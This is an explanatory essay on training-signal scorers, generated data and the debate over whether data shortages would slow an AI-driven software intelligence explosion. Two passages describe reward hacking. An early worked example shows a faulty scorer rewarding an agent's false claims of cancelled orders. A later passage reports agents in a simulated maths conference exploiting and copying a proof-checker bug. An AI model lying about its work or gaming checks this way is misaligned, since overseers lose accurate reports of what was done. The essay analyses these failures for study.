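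If an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time and the scorer misjudges one in ten honest attempts, honest attempts earn a reward 34% of the time (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). If the scorer accepts a confident false claim 40% of the time, lying is rewarded more often, and training will shift the agent towards it. The recorded score will rise from 34% to 40% while the number of orders the agent actually cancels falls to zero.

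If honest attempts succeeded 60% of the time, they would earn a reward 58% of the time, and lying would no longer have an advantage. A faulty scorer therefore does the most damage on tasks that the agent can't yet do well, which are the ones it most needs to practise. The random errors in this example are fairly harmless because they don't favour any trick. Li, Sun and Deng likewise point out that random errors cancel out over many updates, while consistent ones build up.

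A database gives the scorer something firmer to check, because a program can compare the records before and after the attempt. It can confirm that the order is cancelled, that Ana has her $12 and that nothing else has changed. The last check matters because an agent could otherwise pass by cancelling every order in the shop. But a strict program can also be wrong. If the cancelling tool has the bug that leaves the stock unchanged, a program that requires three more bags in stock will fail every correct attempt.

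Wang and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of scorer. A program reports what changed in the database, and GPT-5 scores the agent using this report and the transcript. They also trained agents with each kind of scorer alone. The results are averages over the three sizes of agent.

| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench (customer service) | MCP-Universe (real online tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 26.3 | 7.1 |
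| GPT-5 plays the environment | 58.6 | 25.5 | 7.6 |
| Code, with a model that reads the transcript | 57.6 | 24.4 | 9.3 |
| Code, with a program that checks the database | 60.2 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| Code, with both | 66.9 | 31.7 | 10.1 |

When the scorer used only one kind of evidence, agents trained in the coded environments improved slightly or not at all on the three benchmarks, and they got slightly worse on customer service. They improved clearly in the same environments and on the same tasks once the scorer used both kinds.

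Another reason code beat GPT-5 may be that code makes a better scorer possible, which could account for much of its advantage. A shop played by GPT-5 has no database to check, so its scorer presumably had to rely on the transcript, and its results in the table are close to those of coded environments with a transcript scorer.

A language model standing in for an environment can also count failures as successes. In *From Word to World*, GPT-4o-mini completed every text adventure inside the trained model, but only 69% of the same action sequences worked in the original game. An agent trained on the model's scores would have earned full reward for the 31% that failed. The tests of DreamGym and the office agent took place in the original environments, so scoring errors during training may have limited the agents' performance but can't have inflated the test results.

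Even a careful scorer can encourage unintended behavior. Wang and colleagues penalized every badly formatted tool call, and they think this encouraged agents to use a tool when the agents should have declined. The middle-sized agent's score on the hallucination section of BFCLv3 fell from 76.4 to 70.8. People make such mistakes too, and the designers of several well-known benchmarks have had to correct scorers that misjudged agents' work.

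Wang and colleagues tested the reliability of their combined scorer by having GPT-5.1 judge 100 attempts five times each. It changed its verdict about 9% of the time. This test measures only consistency, and a scorer that accepted the same false claim every time would be perfectly consistent. Finding that kind of error requires a person who knows whether the task was done.

Almost anyone could check whether an agent placed a shop order correctly. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose services in which tasks consist of creating, reading and changing records, so a program can find most of the evidence of whether a task succeeded. No such record shows whether a legal contract or a research plan is any good, so an expert has to judge it, and generating more environments doesn't supply more experts.

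## Would generated data keep data shortages from slowing AI progress?

AI research is largely software work, so agents can practise much of it on a computer. If agents did all of it, each generation of agents might design a better one sooner than people could. Forethought uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for this kind of acceleration, which comes from better software while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. It concludes that data shortages would slow such an explosion but not stop it.

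Reed (2026), a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects data to matter far more. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, he argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce systems that surpass people at everything else, because the data on most other skills has to come from the world outside the data centre.

### Why might an acceleration survive a shortage of data?

Forethought's argument runs roughly as follows.

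1. AI systems can practise AI research inside a data centre and check the results there.
2. Progress in software means getting the same abilities from less computing and less data, so it doesn't require ever more data.
3. With enough such progress, AI systems will find a way of learning that is about as *sample-efficient* as a person's, meaning that it needs as few examples.
4. A learning algorithm that works on varied digital tasks will probably work on real-world ones too.
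5. So AI could learn most jobs from an amount of real data that people could collect in months.

AI research is unusually easy to practise. In an August 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, describes giving an AI eight chips and asking it to train a small language model as well as it can. A program measures the result. If the goal is to halve the training time, the AI can also see when it is partway there, which someone trying to prove a theorem often can't.

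The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that such practice would teach an AI to come up with ideas like scaling laws, which predict how a model's error falls as its size and training data grow. The benefit of such an idea may only appear much later, in a large training run. Greenblatt replied that machine learning has few deep ideas and that progress depends more on intuition about the details of experiments. He expects skills learned on small tasks to carry over to real research fairly well.

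Small experiments can mislead, however. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, they could account for a factor of less than 100. Their experiments suggest that most of the rest came from algorithms whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. An AI that tested such an algorithm only on small models might discard it. Forethought accepts that this problem could "very plausibly" block the explosion, but classes it as a shortage of computing, not data.

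The argument for extending progress from digital to real-world tasks relies on the distinction between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm learned both games. Engineers designed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Forethought adds that AI companies could deliberately select for algorithms that learn new kinds of task well. They could develop a learning algorithm on mathematics and programming, test how quickly it learns a video game or specialised accounting software, and then try it on a few physical tasks.

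These examples show that an algorithm can work in a new domain, but not that it needs little data there. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself to learn Go, and Transformers that control robots still need large collections of recordings. People are better evidence, because they learn quickly in fields evolution never prepared them for, such as physics. But that only shows that such a learner is possible, not that AI systems would find one soon.

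Forethought estimates that, with such a learner, 1,000 people in each job could provide about 300 years of experience by wearing cameras and recording their screens for four months. It is less sure that companies would share their data. In its example, three firms that supply bread, butter and cheese each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, and the third firm captures $4 of that because the others need it. Each firm would therefore rather hold out for $4 than accept $3, an equal share of the $9, so the deal may never happen. Forethought still guesses that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

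### What costs does Forethought concede?

Developers now improve their data mostly by drawing on existing human skill. They filter out bad writing, pay experts for demonstrations, and have agents rebuild software that engineers wrote. Once AI outperforms the best people, it will have to create examples better than any that exist, by thinking for longer or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Forethought expects this to work, but to be harder than drawing on human skill.

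New techniques have another drawback, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models were trained on a huge body of human writing and code about the Transformer. If AI invents a replacement, no such body will exist, so the AI may be worse at using the replacement than the Transformer. It can generate millions of worked examples, but that takes computing power, and models often learn less from generated text than from human text.

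Forethought gives an example of how AI progress could keep accelerating despite data shortages. Without shortages, AI in this example takes 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If shortages make each step take 50% longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months. Progress is slower but still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the total time.

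This works only if the handicap stays about the same from one step to the next. In the example, the handicap would have to grow fourfold to cancel the acceleration, but only because the example assumes a fourfold speed-up. If the steps would have taken four months and three months without shortages, a handicap one-third larger in the second step would cancel it. The handicap may well grow, since answers may become harder to check as they go further beyond what people can do.

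One reader of the essay raised a more basic problem. Good judgement about which experiments to run has to keep up with a changing field, and there are few examples to learn it from, so an AI may need to learn as efficiently as a person before the acceleration can begin. Forethought replies that AI could match human researchers overall without this, by making up for poor judgement with constant checking and much greater speed. That is possible, but the acceleration would then have to start with AI that learns less efficiently than people and has poor judgement about which experiments to run.

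### Why does Reed expect years of delay?

Needing a thousand times less data doesn't help a learner when there is no data, and Reed thinks this is the situation for most skills. The internet contains a lot of advice about running a company, but hardly any record of someone doing it step by step. Programming is the main exception, because the code online is the work itself. For other jobs, he says, training on text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

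Companies could record the missing work, but Reed thinks this would be slow. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, he told Transformer, developers would need months of recordings to begin, their first attempt would fail, and they would then need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. He expects such delays to add up to several years.

Neither Forethought nor Reed expects AI to learn chipmaking without data from chipmakers. They differ mainly over whether collecting and using that data would take months or years. Forethought's shorter estimate assumes a new learning algorithm that can learn from messy recordings as an apprentice would. Reed doubts that AI systems could develop such an algorithm in isolation, because they would have no realistic problems on which to compare learning algorithms.

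They might also be unable to tell whether they were improving. For one set of programming problems, according to Reed, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. His essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. An isolated AI might keep raising its scores on tests of business skill without getting better at business.

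His most ambitious claim is that some data can't exist until someone acts. Suppose a company wants to know whether customers will pay $5 for a bag of smoked pinto beans. A model can simulate a million customers, but it has to make up their preferences, and the real customers may not know whether they'd buy the beans until they see the bag.

This is a good argument against relying on simulation, but a weaker one for Reed's conclusion that AI has to learn through deployment across the economy. If the company offers the beans to 400 people, it will learn the share of buyers to within about five percentage points. But such trials take time, and the results may go out of date when competitors respond.

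### Does the catch-22 hold?

Transformer reports the sceptics' argument that current models don't understand messy real-world settings well enough to generate data that captures them, and won't understand those settings until they have such data.

The catch-22 would hold if a generator's own output were the only new input, but generated data can also draw on recordings from elsewhere, correct assumptions, verifiers and computation. A model can also have partial understanding, which the catch-22 leaves out. If it solves a kind of problem only occasionally, it can still learn from the solutions that a proof checker accepts.

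The model does need some chance of success to begin with. If it succeeds once in a billion attempts, there may never be a verified success to train on. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says this is why developers also need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations.

A small amount of real data can also be enough to start this process. Zhou and colleagues adapted their world model with only 120 real attempts at each robot task, yet practice in it improved the policy's performance on the real robot. The world model didn't need to be able to simulate the tasks before it was trained on these recordings, and its simulations could still be imperfect afterwards.

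In AI research, a training run in a data centre is a real experiment, so an AI that proposes a new algorithm can test it without needing a generator to predict the result.

In practice, the answer depends on how long it takes to check results independently of the generator. In the table, the 60 years for an anti-ageing drug come from Transformer, and the other times are rough assumptions. The last column assumes that 100 checks run at once.

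| Task | What checks an attempt | Time per check | Time for 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a program | Software tests | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Pouring from a new jug | A robot's attempt | 2 minutes | 3 hours |
| Speeding up the training of a small model | A training run | 1 hour | 4 days |
| Choosing a product to sell | Customers | 1 month | 8 years |
| Slowing ageing with a drug | Patients' health | 60 years | 6,000 years |

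More chips or robots would further shorten the first three of these times. For products and drugs, nothing shortens the wait for a single result, so a company would have to run many more trials at once or learn from far fewer.

Transformer also mentions Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's case study of self-driving cars. The cars followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours, because safety and practical limits slowed each round of learning. This is good evidence that checks can be slow and dangerous, but not of a closed circle, since the cars did learn to drive.

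A fast verifier with a flaw spreads errors quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers but had no power to stop the rest.

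### Is generated data the same as a better learner?

People often confuse the claim that generated data can replace real data with the claim that better learners will need less real data. Forethought connects the two by measuring sample efficiency as how much real-world data AI needs to learn a job. Synthetic data is then one of four ways to improve sample efficiency, along with better training algorithms, learning from material in the prompt without retraining, and entirely new approaches to AI.

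Researchers can put both on the same scale. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) does this for models that are learning a new domain. It trains a reference method on different amounts of data from that domain and fits the usual loss curve, L(D) = L_∞ + kD^(−α). If another method S reaches a loss of L_S, the amount of data that the reference method would need to match it is

D(S) = (k/(L_S − L_∞))^(1/α).

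Dividing D(S) for one method by D(S) for another shows how much more efficiently the first uses its data. Kim and colleagues used a similar calculation to find that their best generated text was as useful as 1.8 times as much human text. The measure doesn't show whether a gain came from generated data or from a better learner, so an experiment has to vary the two separately.

The gap between AI and people is much larger than 1.8. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly 100,000 to a million times as many. Part of the gap exists because models cover more than any person learns, such as a hundred languages along with medicine and law. But the gap is also large for a single skill. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that self-driving cars use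 at least 1,000 times as much data as the teenager, even counting the teenager's first 16 years of life.

Larger models would not close the gap on current trends. A standard formula for a language model's loss is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With the constants from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, a is 0.34 and b is 0.28. If a developer divides the computing between size and data in the best way, the size term is b/a, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total loss. It would then need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must learn in a different way from today's models.

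Generated data can't remove the need for the sample-efficient learner that Forethought hopes for, unless other data, a verifier or long computation supplies the missing information. Suppose a generator learned from five pours with a new jug and produced data as useful as 5,000 real pours. Without one of those other sources, it would have learned from five pours what an ordinary policy learns from 5,000, so the generator would already be a sample-efficient learner.

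Past progress in making models learn more efficiently is not very encouraging either. Reed says that most of the efficiency gains seem to come from better data. Forethought grants that this may be true of a large part of the gains, and says it is unclear how much sample efficiency in training has improved. This weakens its argument, because the forecasts of an explosion extrapolate those same gains. Forethought can still cite human learning as an example, and an explosion would put far more research effort into the problem than people have so far.

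### What evidence would change each side's mind?

Genewein and colleagues think a lack of data may be a friction rather than a fundamental barrier if more computing can produce enough useful data. They leave open whether it can, and whether the text people now write with AI's help will improve later models.

A system can't always learn to act from recordings of others. Suppose the person in the recordings knows which of two cups contains the beans and always picks that cup. A model that imitates the person without knowing where the beans are may pick a cup at random, then treat its own choice as evidence that the beans are there. More recordings of the same kind would not fix this.

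They also leave open whether models trained on human ideas can form fundamentally new ones. They doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity. If they are right, better AI will have to discover new concepts by experiment, and progress will be limited by how fast physical experiments can be run. The Newton example is only a thought experiment, but it is a reason to test whether generated data can help models do more than recombine what people already know.

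The most useful measurement would be how much real data each new generation of models needs to learn a new skill. Forethought's view becomes more likely if the number of recordings needed to reach a given success rate falls steeply, say from 1,000 to 300 to 100 over three generations, and Reed's becomes more likely if it falls slowly, say from 1,000 to 900 to 850. The skill should be new to all the models, such as a game invented for the test, because later models may otherwise have seen more of it in training. Running the test with and without generated data would show how much of any improvement came from the generator.

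A more direct test of whether learning algorithms transfer would be to teach a physical job to a learner developed only on digital tasks. If it needed about as many examples as a person does, that would undercut much of Reed's argument. If it needed thousands of hours to learn kitchen work despite learning new software quickly, Forethought would have to give up much of its own argument.

Developers could test Forethought's two concessions too. They could teach a model a new technique from a handful of papers and see whether the model uses it as well as an old one. They could also check whether progress has slowed in fields where training data is already close to the best human level. Forethought finds it plausible that it hasn't, and says that if so, passing that level probably won't slow progress much.

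Companies' spending is weaker evidence. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that building skills into models one at a time makes little sense if a human-like learner is close. Forethought notes that Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, reportedly had revenue of about $2 billion a year by mid-2026. A fall in such spending would be a sign that new skills need less human data. Continued growth would be harder to interpret, since a company that expects a better learner in three years still has products to sell until then.

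*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes isolating the role of data in past software progress. One way would be to train both an old and a new algorithm on an old dataset and on a new one. If the new algorithm does much better than the old one on the old data, researchers have been finding better learning algorithms, and AI might find more. If most of the improvement comes from the new data, Forethought would have to explain where the next such improvement will come from once people can no longer supply it.
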